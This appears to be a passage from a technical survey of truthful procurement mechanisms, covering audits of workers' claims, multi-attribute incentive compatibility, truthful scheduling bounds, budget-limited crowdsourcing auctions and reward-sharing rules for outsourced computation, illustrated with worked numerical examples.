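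Suppose workers of the claimed type pass test A 90% of the time and pretenders pass it 30% of the time. For test B, the figures are 60% and 40%. The buyer could give test A and accept a random two thirds of the workers that pass. Workers of the claimed type would then be accepted 60% of the time, just as with test B, but pretenders would be accepted only 20% of the time. Test A is therefore more discerning for this claim. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that if each type has a test that is more discerning than all the others in this sense, the buyer loses nothing by always giving that test to workers that claim the type.

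A claim may not have a single best test. Suppose one test exposes slow workers and another exposes workers with too little memory, but the buyer can give only one. If the buyer picks between them with equal probability, each kind of pretender gets through half the time. This deters pretenders that would earn at least half as much by being honest as by passing.

The buyer's choice of test determines how easily one type can pass for another, so fixed detection probabilities may not describe the situation correctly. If honest workers always pass the test for their own type, Ball and Kattwinkel find that fixed probabilities are sufficient when

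$$\alpha(C\mid A)\;\ge\;\alpha(B\mid A)\,\alpha(C\mid B)$$

for all types A, B and C, where $\alpha(B\mid A)$ is the chance that type A passes the test for type B. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is Green and Laffont's nested range condition.

Capable workers can always fail on purpose, so a buyer cannot use a test to reserve a benefit for incapable ones. The cutoff mechanism and the scoring-rule mechanisms of Meir and colleagues give workers no reason to fail deliberately, because a better result never lowers the payment.

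Imperfect tests can also reduce the extra amount a buyer pays because costs are private, even if the only punishment is losing the job. Ball and Kattwinkel show this for a seller, and the same reasoning applies to a buyer with the roles reversed. In the earlier example of a job worth 100 and one worker with a cost spread evenly between 0 and 100, the buyer offered 50 and made 25 on average. Suppose a test has probability $1-e^{-0.02k}$ of exposing a worker that misstates its cost by $k$, or about 18% for a misstatement of 10. The buyer then does best to hire the worker if its cost is at most about 64. It pays between 36 and 64, depending on the reported cost, and its average profit rises to about 29.6.

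### What competition adds

In the mechanisms of Meir and colleagues, workers do not compete, since each worker's payment depends only on its own report and result. In an auction, a liar can take the job from an honest worker, which violates the requirement that an honest worker always receive what its capability is worth. The gain from a lie also depends on the rivals' reports, so the buyer cannot calculate the necessary audit rate from one worker's report alone. Caragiannis and colleagues add that the buyer cannot catch a machine that lies about its speed without giving it some work, and the amount of work may depend on the other machines' reports.

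Competition can also reduce the number of audits needed. In *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, Erlanson and Kleiner (2020) study a principal who must accept or reject a policy using several people's private information and cannot pay them. Under the best rule, the principal groups the lowest types together, as in the cutoff mechanism, and checks a specific claim only if it changes the decision. A buyer choosing one worker might therefore check only the winner.

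*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) presents an auction in which each seller states a price per sample and the variance of its data. A lower variance means more informative samples. The buyer scores each seller by multiplying price by variance and chooses the lowest score. The runner-up's score determines the total payment, and the winner's stated variance determines how many samples it must deliver.

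Suppose the winner has a cost of 1 per sample and a true variance of 4, and the runner-up's score is 9. For one possible weight on accuracy, the winner faces these choices if the buyer doesn't test the data:

| Stated variance | Samples delivered | Total payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 180 | 140 |
| 4, the truth | 80 | 180 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 180 | 60 |

Claiming a variance of 2 halves the winner's work without reducing its pay. If the buyer can measure the true variance after delivery and refuses to pay for data worse than promised, the winner loses 40 by making the same claim. Reporting both cost and quality truthfully is then a dominant strategy.

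A noisy test can drive honest sellers away. If the buyer refuses to pay whenever the measured variance is above the stated one, an honest winner goes unpaid about half the time, and its expected profit falls from 100 to 10. Hu and colleagues recommend a more lenient test. If the test wrongly rejects an honest winner 5% of the time, the winner's expected profit is 91, and the test needs to catch a false claim of 2 only about 27% of the time to deter it.

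When the test is noisy, the exact truth may not be the seller's best report. Hu and colleagues prove that understating quality slightly and asking a slightly higher price is close to optimal for the seller, whatever the rivals report. Both adjustments shrink towards zero as the buyer purchases more samples, so this approach suits large orders better than a single task that can only succeed or fail.

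## Workers with several private attributes

A seller in the data auction of Hu and colleagues reports both a price and the quality of its samples. When cost is the only private attribute, workers can be ranked from best to worst, and a worker can only overstate or understate its cost. With two private attributes, which worker is better can depend on the job. A supplier that can make 500 units at 6 each is better for a small order, but one that can make 2,000 at 7 each may be better for a large one. A worker can also combine lies, such as by exaggerating both its quality and its price so that its offer looks no better than before.

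### Why checking one attribute at a time is not enough

When a worker's only private attribute is cost, payments can make an allocation rule truthful if reporting a higher cost never gets the worker more work. With several private attributes, a rule can meet this condition for each attribute separately and still give workers a reason to lie.

Gujar and Narahari's *An Optimal Multi-Unit Combinatorial Procurement Auction with Single Minded Bidders* considers a supplier who can make either of two bundles of goods, but not both, and has a private cost for each. They propose calculating a virtual cost for each bundle and choosing the assignment with the lowest total virtual cost. A supplier never wins a bundle by reporting a higher cost for it, so the rule passes both tests.

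Suppose the buyer needs to get one of two bundles from this supplier and can get the other elsewhere, at the same price whichever bundle that is. Low costs are common for the first bundle, so its virtual cost is three times its actual cost. The second bundle's virtual cost is twice its actual cost.

| True costs | Virtual costs | Bundle the supplier makes | Extra pay for the second bundle that keeps it honest |
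|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 12 and 14 | first | at most 3 |
| 10 and 14 | 30 and 28 | second | at least 4 |

No payments meet both requirements, so the rule is not truthful here. Gujar and Narahari check their rule everywhere except on the boundary where the supplier switches from one bundle to the other, which is where it fails. The rule is truthful if both virtual costs rise at the same constant rate.

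The correct test looks at all the attributes together. Let $t_j$ be a worker's cost for task $j$, and let $a_j(t)$ be 1 if it gets the task by reporting $t$ and 0 otherwise. Adding the honesty conditions for two types, $t$ and $t'$, cancels the payments and leaves

$$\sum_j \big[a_j(t') - a_j(t)\big]\,(t'_j - t_j) \le 0.$$

This condition is called weak monotonicity. Between the two rows of the table, the supplier loses a bundle whose cost rose by 6 and gains one whose cost rose by 7, so the sum is 1 and the rule violates the condition. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) notes that every truthful rule satisfies weak monotonicity. For deterministic rules, the condition is also sufficient for truthfulness if any mixture of two possible types is itself a possible type.

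### Cost and capacity

Private cost and private capacity are easier to handle together, because capacity limits how much a worker can make without changing what a unit costs. Let $X(c,q)$ be the expected order of a worker that reports unit cost $c$ and capacity $q$, let $\rho(c,q)$ be its expected profit if both reports are true, and let $\bar c$ be the highest possible cost. Gujar and Narahari prove that an auction is BIC and individually rational exactly when:

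1. $X(c,q)$ never rises with $c$, whatever the capacity.
2. $\rho(c,q) = \rho(\bar c,q) + \int_c^{\bar c} X(u,q)\,du$.
3. $\rho(c,q)$ is never negative and never falls as $q$ rises.

The first two conditions apply the single-cost theorem at each capacity, and the third deters workers from understating capacity. Together they also deter workers from misreporting cost and capacity at once. Suppose a worker with a cost of 6 and a capacity of 500 considers reporting 9 and 300. It would do at least as well by reporting 6 and 300, because a worker with the same cost whose capacity really was 300 would face the same choice and have no reason to lie about its cost. By the third condition, reporting 6 and 500 is at least as good as reporting 6 and 300.

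The Archer and Tardos payment, calculated at the reported capacity, meets these conditions, so the buyer pays the supplier each unit's own critical value. Assuming all suppliers' costs follow the same distribution, the supplier that gained 940 by withholding ten units in the earlier four-supplier example would now lose 40, because withholding no longer raises the price of the units it still sells.

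To minimise what it pays, the buyer ranks workers by virtual cost, calculated from the distribution of costs among workers of the same capacity. This works directly only if virtual cost does not rise with capacity. Suppose each unit is worth 100 to the buyer, and its only supplier can make either 100 or 200 units. Small suppliers' unit costs are spread evenly between 40 and 100, and large suppliers' between 0 and 100. The buyer would like to offer 70 per unit to a small supplier and 50 to a large one. But a large supplier with a unit cost of 60 would earn nothing by being honest and 1,000 by claiming to be small. Gujar and Narahari assume that such cases do not arise, although economies of scale could easily produce them.

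They also assume that a penalty stops workers from overstating capacity, and they call this assumption important. Without the penalty, if the buyer paid for whole orders regardless of delivery, a worker could claim any capacity. To keep reports truthful, the auction would then have to give honest workers the same profit whatever their capacity, so a worker able to supply 500 units would earn the same as one able to supply 5.

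Mak and Lam (2022), in *Two-Stage Auction Mechanism for Long-Term Participation in Crowdsourcing*, replace the assumed penalty with payment for completed work. Workers first bid a unit cost and a maximum amount of work, and the platform uses the same formula to set the pay for each worker's full assignment. After submitting the work, each worker receives a share of that pay equal to the share of the assignment the buyer finds acceptable. If the cheapest supplier in the four-supplier example claimed 600 units instead of 500, the extra 100 would be priced at only 8 each. Its average pay on the 500 units it can deliver would fall from 10 to about 9.67 per unit, and the buyer would still be 100 units short.

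When the buyer pays only for acceptable work, a worker's bid also reflects its quality. A worker that spends 4 on each unit and expects 80% of its units to pass spends 5 per acceptable unit, so its best bid is 5.

### Cost and quality

In a scoring auction, each worker offers a quality and a price, which the buyer combines into a score. *Crowdsourcing with uncertain quality* (Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft, 2013) builds on the scoring auctions of the economist Yeon-Koo Che, in which the score is the value of the promised quality minus the price, and the highest score wins. In the second-score version, the winner receives the value of its promised quality minus the runner-up's score.

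Suppose worker A can deliver software worth 150 at a cost of 90, and worker B can deliver software worth 100 at a cost of 50. Their true scores are 60 and 50, so A wins, receives 150 − 50 = 100 and makes a profit of 10. A's profit equals its true score minus B's, as long as A delivers what it promised. But if A could promise software worth 180 and still deliver software worth 150, its payment would rise to 130. Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft object that earlier scoring auctions rely on outside enforcement, cancellation or a very heavy fine to prevent this, and that these measures do not work when workers are unsure of their own quality.

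A buyer that knows what the work costs can pay for quality according to results. *A Mechanism to Optimally Balance Cost and Quality of Labeling Tasks* (Bhat, Nath and colleagues, 2014) studies a buyer that hires experts to answer a yes-or-no question before making a decision. The experts' costs are public, but only they know how often they are right. The buyer chooses the experts who give the highest expected gain, given their declared accuracies, then makes its decision and later learns the true answer. It then pays each hired expert their cost plus a fixed share of the amount by which the realised gain exceeds the gain expected without that expert.

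For example, suppose a company is equally likely to be a good or a bad investment. Investing gains 100 if it is good and loses 120 if it is bad, so without advice the buyer stays out. An expert who is right 80% of the time charges 10 and receives half of the gain:

| Company | Expert's answer | Probability | Gain after the expert's cost | Payment | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.4 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
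| bad | good | 0.1 | −130 | −55 | −65 |
| good or bad | bad | 0.5 | −10 | 5 | −5 |

The expert expects a profit of 9. An expert who is right only 60% of the time would not be worth hiring, and would lose 2 on average by claiming to be right 80% of the time. With several experts, honesty is an ex post equilibrium but not a dominant strategy, because each expert's pay depends on how accurate the others really are.

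This mechanism does not extend easily to private costs. If the expert claimed a cost of 14 instead of 10, it would receive 4 more in reimbursement and lose only 2 from its share of the gain. The mechanism also requires the buyer to learn the true answer eventually. Investors usually do, but a buyer who needs labels for a large collection of documents may not.

In the auction of Hu and colleagues, both cost and quality are private. Let $V$ be the winner's stated variance, $s_2$ the runner-up's score and $\beta$ the buyer's weight on accuracy. The winner must deliver $\sqrt{\beta}\,V/\sqrt{s_2}$ samples for a total payment of $\sqrt{\beta s_2}$. If $V$ is true, the amount of information the buyer gets doesn't depend on $V$, so the auction works like a second-price auction for information. But a seller can halve its stated variance and double its price, which leaves its score unchanged and lets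 it deliver half as many samples for the same total payment. If the buyer can measure the true variance after delivery, refusing to pay for data worse than promised deters this combined lie too.

Hu and colleagues simulate sellers' incentives when a buyer wants to know how often an image classifier agrees with human labels. Sellers may reuse labels or hire people whose answers are closely related, so they report how many independent labels per image their data are worth. Without a test, a seller does best to exaggerate as much as possible. With a lenient test, its best report is slightly below the truth, and with a strict test, much further below. The simulations assume that the other sellers are honest and that the seller states its true cost, so they do not show whether a seller could profit by lying about both its cost and its labels.

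The buyer should allow for workers understating their quality as well as exaggerating it. In *A Misreport- and Collusion-Proof Crowdsourcing Mechanism without Quality Verification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the buyer sets pay and workload from workers' own claims about their quality. When low-quality workers are common, the buyer must pay them well to report their quality truthfully, and high-quality workers may then gain by claiming to be low-quality.

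### When the worker or the buyer has to learn the quality

A worker may misreport its quality because it is lying or because it does not know the true value. In Hu and colleagues' paper, the buyer voids the contract in either case if the delivered data fail the test. This deters lying but does not help an ignorant worker learn its true quality.

A proper scoring rule can make it worthwhile for a worker to investigate before bidding. Suppose a worker's success rate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, and the worker can pay 2 to find out which. Under the earlier rule that pays $2rs-r^2$ for a report $r$ and a result $s$, an honest worker expects to earn the square of its estimated success rate. Without investigating, it reports 0.6 and expects 0.36. If it investigates, it expects an average of 0.40, before subtracting the cost. The buyer can make investigating worthwhile by multiplying the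 payment by a little over 50, leaving aside the effect on who wins the job. Papakonstantinou and Bogetoft add such a payment to a second-score auction and set its size so that workers investigate as thoroughly as they can, although even a careful and honest estimate may be wrong.

If nobody knows the workers' quality in advance, the buyer can learn it by trying different workers. It must then decide how to divide the work between testing workers and using those that look best so far, which is called a multi-armed bandit problem. Workers in this kind of mechanism report their costs but not their quality, so they cannot lie about quality directly.

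Jain, Gujar and colleagues (2015), in *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance*, consider a buyer who wants every answer in a long series of labelling tasks to reach a target accuracy. The buyer keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of each worker's accuracy, and picks the cheapest team that would reach the target under the optimistic estimates. If that team would miss the target under the pessimistic estimates, the buyer adds more workers.

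With private costs, this method is not monotone, because the buyer adds the extra workers without regard to their costs. A worker could raise its reported cost, drop out of the cheapest team and still get work as one of the extra workers. Jain and colleagues therefore have the buyer hire everyone until the cheapest team reaches the target even under the pessimistic estimates, then stop learning and use that team for all the remaining tasks. Reporting a higher cost can now only remove a worker from the final team or leave its work unchanged. To get truthful reports this way, the buyer has to pay every worker during the learning phase.

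Learning also makes the payments hard to calculate. The usual formula requires the buyer to know how much work a worker would have received if it had reported a higher cost. But a different report might have changed whom the buyer hired, and therefore what the buyer learned, and the buyer can't rerun the tasks to find out.

Jain and colleagues avoid this problem with a method by Moshe Babaioff and colleagues, in which the buyer occasionally replaces a worker's reported cost with a higher one and observes the result. Suppose a worker reports a cost of 4, the maximum is 10, and the buyer replaces the report one time in ten with a random number between 4 and 10. The buyer always pays the worker its reported cost for each unit, and adds a bonus of (10 − 4)/0.1 = 60 per unit when the report has been replaced.

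If the worker would get 20 units at any cost below 7 and none above, its rent should be 3 × 20 = 60. The replacement falls below 7 in 5% of cases, and the bonus is then 1,200, so the average is 60. The full procedure sometimes draws again, which changes these figures slightly. Workers that care only about average profit will report honestly, but this worker usually only covers its costs.

According to Jain and colleagues, earlier work on advertising auctions shows that avoiding such randomness increases the loss from not knowing the qualities at the start. A deterministic truthful mechanism must choose whom to try without using the bids, and its loss grows at least as fast as $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With random payments, the loss can grow as slowly as $T^{1/2}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, the loss is 10,000 for the deterministic mechanism and 1,000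 with random payments.

*An Optimal Bidimensional Multi-Armed Bandit Auction for Multi-unit Procurement* adds capacity to the workers' private information. The buyer purchases one unit at a time from the worker whose optimistic value minus virtual cost is highest. A change in one worker's bid must never move a unit from one rival to another, because such a move would let the worker influence what the buyer learns about them. Honest reporting is best only on average over the rivals' types and the quality of the work, whereas in Jain and colleagues' mechanism it is best for every possible record of right and wrong answers.

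Both mechanisms assume that each worker's quality is fixed. In Jain and colleagues' mechanism, the buyer does not update its estimates after the trial, so a worker that can control its effort could work carefully at first and carelessly once it is on the team.

### A separate speed for each task

In the unrelated-machines problem, each of $n$ machines has a separate private time for every task, so one may be fast at rendering images and slow at sorting data while another is the reverse. The buyer wants to finish all the tasks as early as possible. Nisan and Ronen's MinWork mechanism is truthful but can take up to $n$ times as long as the best schedule. In 1999 they conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism could guarantee better.

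Weak monotonicity shows why honesty is costly here. If a machine reports shorter times for the tasks it already has and longer times for all the others, its assignment cannot change, because any change would make the sum positive. Now suppose two machines each need one hour for each of three tasks. There are two cases:

- **One machine gets one task and the other gets two.** Suppose the first machine's time for its own task falls almost to zero, and its times for the other two rise very slightly. It must keep exactly the same task, so the other machine still works for two hours. The best schedule would now take about one hour.
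- **One machine gets all three tasks.** Suppose its time for one of them falls almost to zero and its other times fall very slightly. It must keep all three and works for about two hours, when the best schedule would again take about one.

No deterministic truthful mechanism can therefore guarantee a factor below 2. Extending this argument to more machines took over two decades. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) describes improvements to 2.41 and then 2.61, followed by more than ten years without progress. Later work raised the bound to 3, and then to a number that grows with the square root of $n$. Christodoulou and colleagues proved the conjecture in 2023. They show that every truthful mechanism assigns some sets of tasks to one machine even though the others could share them and finish about $n$ times sooner. The result holds even with unlimited computing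 time.

Random assignment roughly halves the factor. Li (2026), in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling*, determines the best guarantee for mechanisms in which honesty maximises a machine's average profit:

| Machines | Best deterministic factor | Best factor with randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | about 1.506 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | between 2.5 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 | between 3 and 3.28 |
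| 6 | 6 | between 3.5 and 3.63 |
| 7 or more | $n$ | $(n+1)/2$ |

Li's general lower bound matches that of Wang and colleagues. The best earlier mechanism for any number of machines guaranteed $(n+5)/2$, according to *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*.

The lower bound comes from a case in which one central machine must do a one-hour task that no other machine can do in a reasonable time. Each of the other $n-1$ machines shares one task with the central machine, and either of the two can do it in an hour. The best schedule gives each shared task to the outer machine and takes one hour. But because both machines take the same time on a shared task, a rule that considers each task separately and treats machines alike gives each machine a 50% chance of getting it, even though the central machine is already busy. Li shows that a truthful mechanism with any fixed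 guarantee must effectively set these chances task by task. The central machine's expected working time is then $1 + (n-1)/2 = (n+1)/2$ hours.

A stricter standard requires honesty to be each machine's best choice whatever the random draws turn out to be, not only on average. For a broad class of mechanisms that meet this standard, *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling* (2026) proves that the factor must be at least about $n/12$. Li cites a mechanism that achieves about $n/2$, so the exact factor is still unknown.

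These bounds are worst cases over all possible times. Christodoulou and colleagues note that a deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a factor of 2 if each task has a known short time and a known long time, and every machine takes one or the other. The bounds also apply only when payments depend on nothing but the reports, so they do not limit Nisan and Ronen's compensation-and-bonus mechanism.

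## Truthful auctions in crowdsourcing and outsourced-computation markets

In most of the auctions described so far, the workers' reports determine how much the buyer spends. But a requester on a crowdsourcing platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs like labelling images, often has a fixed budget and wants to buy as much work as possible with it. The information rents that keep workers honest come out of that budget, so the requester can hire fewer workers.

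### Hiring under a fixed budget

Suppose a requester has 12 to spend, and five workers could each do one equally useful task, at costs of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. If the requester knew these costs, it could hire the first four and pay each exactly its cost, for a total of 11. But workers who are paid whatever cost they report will exaggerate it.

Yaron Singer introduced the proportional-share rule for this problem in 2010. The requester sorts the workers by reported cost and hires the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

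$$c_k \le \frac{B}{k}.$$

Here $B$ is the budget, so the most expensive worker hired costs no more than an equal share of it.

| Place | Reported cost | Equal share of 12 | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | no |
| 5 | 6 | 2.4 | no |

Each of the three workers then receives its critical value, the highest cost it could have reported and still got the job. This is the smaller of $B/k$ and the next worker's cost. Here it is 4, so the requester spends 12 in total. If the fourth worker's cost were 3.5, the three would receive 3.5 each, because a worker that reported more would drop to fourth place, where the equal share is only 3. No payment exceeds $B/k$, so the total never exceeds the budget.

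If the requester paid everyone the highest accepted cost, 3, the third worker could raise their own pay by reporting almost 4. *Allocating Tasks to Workers with Matching Constraints*, by Goel, Nikzad and Singla, addresses a related problem that arises when workers have different skills, such as the languages they can translate. If the requester pays every worker at the same rate per unit of value, some may gain by understating their costs. Threshold payments remove this incentive too.

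The proportional-share rule always buys at least half as many tasks as the requester could have bought by paying each worker's exact cost. If the rule stops after $k$ workers, each remaining worker costs more than $B/(k+1)$, so even the whole budget could pay for at most $k$ of them. The rule can buy exactly half, for example when the budget is 100, 50 workers have no costs and another 50 have a cost of 2. Splitting the budget among 51 workers would give each about 1.96, less than the 51st worker's cost, so the requester hires only the 50 workers with no costs and pays them 2 each. If it had known everyone's costs, it could have hired all 100.

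Anari, Goel and Nikzad, in *Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, describe the same rule as a falling price. The requester starts with a price that everyone would accept and lowers it until the budget covers everyone still willing to work. They improve on this by buying only part of the more expensive workers' time. For example, the requester could buy the fraction

$$f(c) = \ln\!\left(e - \frac{c}{r}\right)$$

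of a worker's time, or none if this is negative, and set $r$ as high as the budget allows. With the 100 workers above, $r$ is about 1.41. The requester buys all the time of the workers with no costs, for 1.41 each, and 26% of the others' time, for 0.59 each. It gets the equivalent of about 63 tasks for the same 100. A worker with no costs accepts the lower pay because claiming a cost of 2 would bring it only 0.59.

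This matches the general guarantee of $1-1/e$, or about 63%, for large markets, where each worker's cost is a tiny part of the budget. Anari and colleagues prove that no truthful mechanism can beat this guarantee. If the tasks are equally valuable and no worker costs more than a twentieth of the budget, the guarantee is about 59%. In small markets, no truthful mechanism, even a randomised one, can guarantee more than half, and *Compensation Design* (2026) cites a randomised mechanism that guarantees exactly half.

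### When workers arrive one at a time

On Mechanical Turk, workers come and go, so a requester can't collect every bid before hiring anyone. In *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets*, Singer and Mittal (2013) use earlier workers' bids to set the price for later workers. Each worker states a cost per task and the maximum number of tasks they want to do. The requester divides the available time into stages so that the number of workers who have arrived roughly doubles from one stage to the next. It doubles its spending from stage to stage as well. At the start of each stage, it sets the price by applying the proportional-share rule to all the bids so far.

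A worker that arrives during the stage can get tasks at this price if its reported cost is no higher. Its own bid doesn't affect the price, so it gains nothing by lying about its cost or understating its capacity. In the earlier example, by contrast, a supplier raised the price of all its units by withholding ten. To deter workers from overstating their capacity, the requester pays nothing to a worker that doesn't finish all its assigned tasks.

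The requester could still miss out on a very productive worker who arrives after others have used up the money. In each stage, the requester therefore chooses at random between two ways of spending. With probability one third, it gives tasks to every acceptable worker until the stage's money runs out. Otherwise, it saves the money for the first acceptable worker who offers to do at least as many tasks as the largest acceptable offer so far.

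The proven guarantee is weak, since it ensures only that the requester gets, on average, at least 1/360 of the tasks it could have bought with full information. Singer and Mittal collected bids from 391 Mechanical Turk workers, who on average asked for 16 cents per task and offered to do 16 tasks. When Singer and Mittal replayed these bids in random orders with budgets from $50 to $1,000, the mechanism bought about half as many tasks as full information would allow, and almost as many as the proportional-share rule bought when it could use all the bids at once. The price usually settled to within a cent or two after 16 to 32 bids.

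These simulations treat the bids as true costs and assume that workers do not choose when to arrive, though a worker who expected a better price in a later stage might wait for it. Bidding did not seem to affect the quality of the work, which was estimating how much of a pie chart was red. Workers hired through an auction were off by 2.57 percentage points on average, compared with 2.59 for workers offered a fixed price.

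*Repeated Descent* (2026) improves the guarantee of posted-price mechanisms by a factor of 200 for tasks whose values overlap, such as several answers to the same question. It also proves that for certain more complicated values, no mechanism that must decide as workers arrive can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result, although mechanisms that collect all the bids first can.

### Buying answers from workers with different skills

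Singer and Mittal count every acceptable task equally, but a requester that wants correct answers cares how skilled each worker is. *A Budget-Limited Mechanism for Category-Aware Crowdsourcing Systems* (Luo and Jennings, 2020) presents an auction called INCARE for questions with two possible answers, such as whether chocolate or honey has more calories. A worker may know a lot about food and nothing about basketball. Workers state a price for each question they are willing to answer, but they do not report their skill, because the requester estimates it for each subject from their answers.

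The requester repeatedly picks the bid with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of money. This favours workers who know the subject and questions that are still open. The requester then accepts the bid if its price is no more than the answer's share of half the budget. This is a version of the proportional-share rule in which the share depends on how much the answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. The other half of the budget leaves room for the threshold payments that winners receive, which can be higher than their bids.

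Luo and Jennings tested INCARE on data from 126 workers and 360 questions. INCARE was up to 40% more accurate than a method that also tracks skill by subject but pays every worker the average cost. With the smallest budget, it was at least 75% more accurate than two methods that give each worker a single skill level. Luo and Jennings did not observe the workers' costs. They assumed that more accurate workers cost more, so the best workers turned down the average payment. This assumption therefore accounts for part of INCARE's advantage over the methods that pay an average.

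INCARE's payments may also depend on answers from people the requester never asked, because a worker's threshold payment depends on whom the requester would have hired without that worker. Jain and colleagues solved this problem by occasionally changing the reported costs at random. Luo and Jennings do not say how the requester would obtain the missing answers.

### Sharing a reward for one computation

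Some computations are much easier to check than to perform. A worker can attach a short proof to its result, which lets the client reject a wrong answer almost at once. The client then worries mainly about the workers' costs and speeds, the two private attributes in the model of Gong and colleagues.

The client offers a fixed reward. It wants an early solution, but it also wants several workers to submit solutions by the deadline, so that no single provider can block the job or dictate the price. A worker can claim to be slower than it is but not faster, because it would then fail to deliver in time and earn nothing. The model also assumes that workers with higher costs are faster. Suppose the reward is 12 and five workers have costs of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 and need 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 minutes, respectively. The reward could cover the costs of at most four workers. Gong and colleagues call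 this number $k^*$ and compare it with the number of solutions the client receives.

Instead of running an auction, the client could promise to divide the reward equally among everyone who submits a solution by the deadline. Three workers would then take part and receive 4 each. A fourth would reduce the shares to 3, which is not enough for a worker with a cost of 5. These are the same workers and payments as under the proportional-share rule, although nobody reports a cost.

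Equal sharing always attracts at least half of $k^*$, and no rule based only on who submits and when can guarantee more. To see why, suppose two workers can both finish only at the deadline. If each has a cost of 6, the client must pay each 6 to get both solutions. If their costs are 8 and 4, the reward still covers both, but the client sees the same two submissions and must divide the reward the same way, so the worker with a cost of 8 stays out.

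When $k^*$ is large, the client can do better by paying faster workers more, because they have higher costs. In the harmonic rule, the fastest worker gets $1/m$ of the reward, the next $1/(m+1)$ and so on, with $m$ as small as possible without exceeding the reward. For three solutions, $m$ is 3 and the prizes are 4, 3 and 2.4. This rule attracts at least

$$\left(1-\frac1e-\frac{8}{k^*}\right)k^*$$

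workers. The fraction approaches 63%, but it exceeds one half only if $k^*$ is at least 61. Gong and colleagues prove that, for large $k^*$, no rule can guarantee a noticeably higher fraction if extra submissions never increase the prizes.

Sharing rules are bad at attracting fast workers. If the client reserves even 10% of the reward for other submissions, a very fast worker whose cost is 95% of the reward stays out, even if the slow workers would accept 1% each. Gong and colleagues show that no sharing rule can guarantee more than one solution in large markets while also meeting even their weakest standard of speed. The exception is when a worker's completion time reveals its cost, because the client can then pay according to that cost and do as well as if it had known the costs from the start.

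### Asking for cost and time

A truthful auction avoids this conflict by asking workers for their costs before fixing the payments. Gong and colleagues call their version the inverse generalised second-price mechanism. With the workers in order of cost and a target $k$ no greater than $k^*$, the client hires the $k-2$ cheapest workers. It also hires the most expensive worker $\ell$ that satisfies

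$$c_\ell + \sum_{i=2}^{k-1} c_i \le R,$$

where $R$ is the reward. Each of the cheap workers receives the next worker's cost, and $\ell$ receives whatever is left.

With a target of 4, the client hires the workers with costs of 1 and 2 and pays them 2 and 3. This leaves 7, which is enough for the fastest worker.

| Worker's cost | Time in minutes | Pay under equal sharing | Pay under the harmonic rule | Pay in the auction |
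|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 | 4 | not hired |
| 5 | 20 | stays out | stays out | not hired |
| 6 | 10 | stays out | stays out | 7 |

All three methods produce three solutions, but the first arrives after 10 minutes in the auction and after 30 minutes under the sharing rules. In general, the auction hires $k-1$ workers, and its first solution arrives as early as the first solution from the fastest group of $k$ workers whose costs the reward could cover. If $k^*$ is 20, the client can therefore get 19 solutions.

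But when $k^*$ is 2, truthful auctions cannot guarantee more than half either. Suppose the reward is 12 and two workers have costs of 4 and 5. If the auction always hires both when the reward covers their costs, the first could claim a cost of up to 7, or the second up to 8, and still be hired. To keep them honest, the client would have to pay them 7 and 8, for a total of 15, which is more than the reward.

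The limit on claims about speed also keeps workers from misreporting their costs. Suppose the cheapest worker claims a cost of 2.5 to move up the order. Since more expensive workers are assumed to be faster, it would also have to claim a time below 40 minutes, which it cannot meet. If it still reports 50 minutes, the client sees that it is both slower and more expensive than another worker, and cancels the auction.

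The cancellation rule is also why honesty is only an ex post equilibrium and not a dominant strategy. If the cheapest worker does report 2.5 and 50 minutes, the worker with a cost of 2 gets nothing by being honest. By claiming to need 55 minutes instead of 40, it would restore a consistent order, get a job and receive 2.5. The rule also lets a saboteur with nothing to lose cancel the auction with one inconsistent report.

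The auction's advantage is the reverse of the usual revelation gap, which is what a buyer loses by insisting on truthful reports. This does not contradict the revelation principle, because workers can submit only a solution under the sharing rules. Gong and colleagues also assume that a worker cannot copy someone else's solution, so workers have to encrypt their submissions. They do not model collusion or workers who can pay more to finish sooner.

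### Matching many users with many provers

Markets for outsourced computation often have many customers at once. One example is the market for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Blockchain services use these proofs to show that they have processed a batch of transactions correctly, and many of them pay specialised firms, called provers, to produce them. *Prooφ* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents an auction for this market in which each user states what a proof is worth to it, and each prover states a cost per proof and a capacity.

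In their example, eight users value a proof at 10, 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 1 and 1. There are three provers:

| Prover | Capacity | Cost per proof | Provisional batch | Highest value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 9, 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The auction proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the tasks from most to least valuable and the provers from cheapest to most expensive, then fill each prover's capacity in turn.
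2. Find the last prover whose cost is no more than the highest value in its batch. This is prover 2, because prover 3's cost of 10 is above 1.
3. Leave this prover out and give the provers before it their full batches.
4. Pay those provers the excluded prover's cost for each proof, and charge their users the highest value in the excluded batch.

Prover 1 therefore makes four proofs at a price of 1 each and earns 4, while its four users pay 9 each. The excluded prover sets the price, so prover 1 cannot raise it by exaggerating its cost, and users cannot lower their charge by understating their values. Wang and colleagues prove that reporting costs and values honestly is a dominant strategy. The users' payments always cover the provers' pay.

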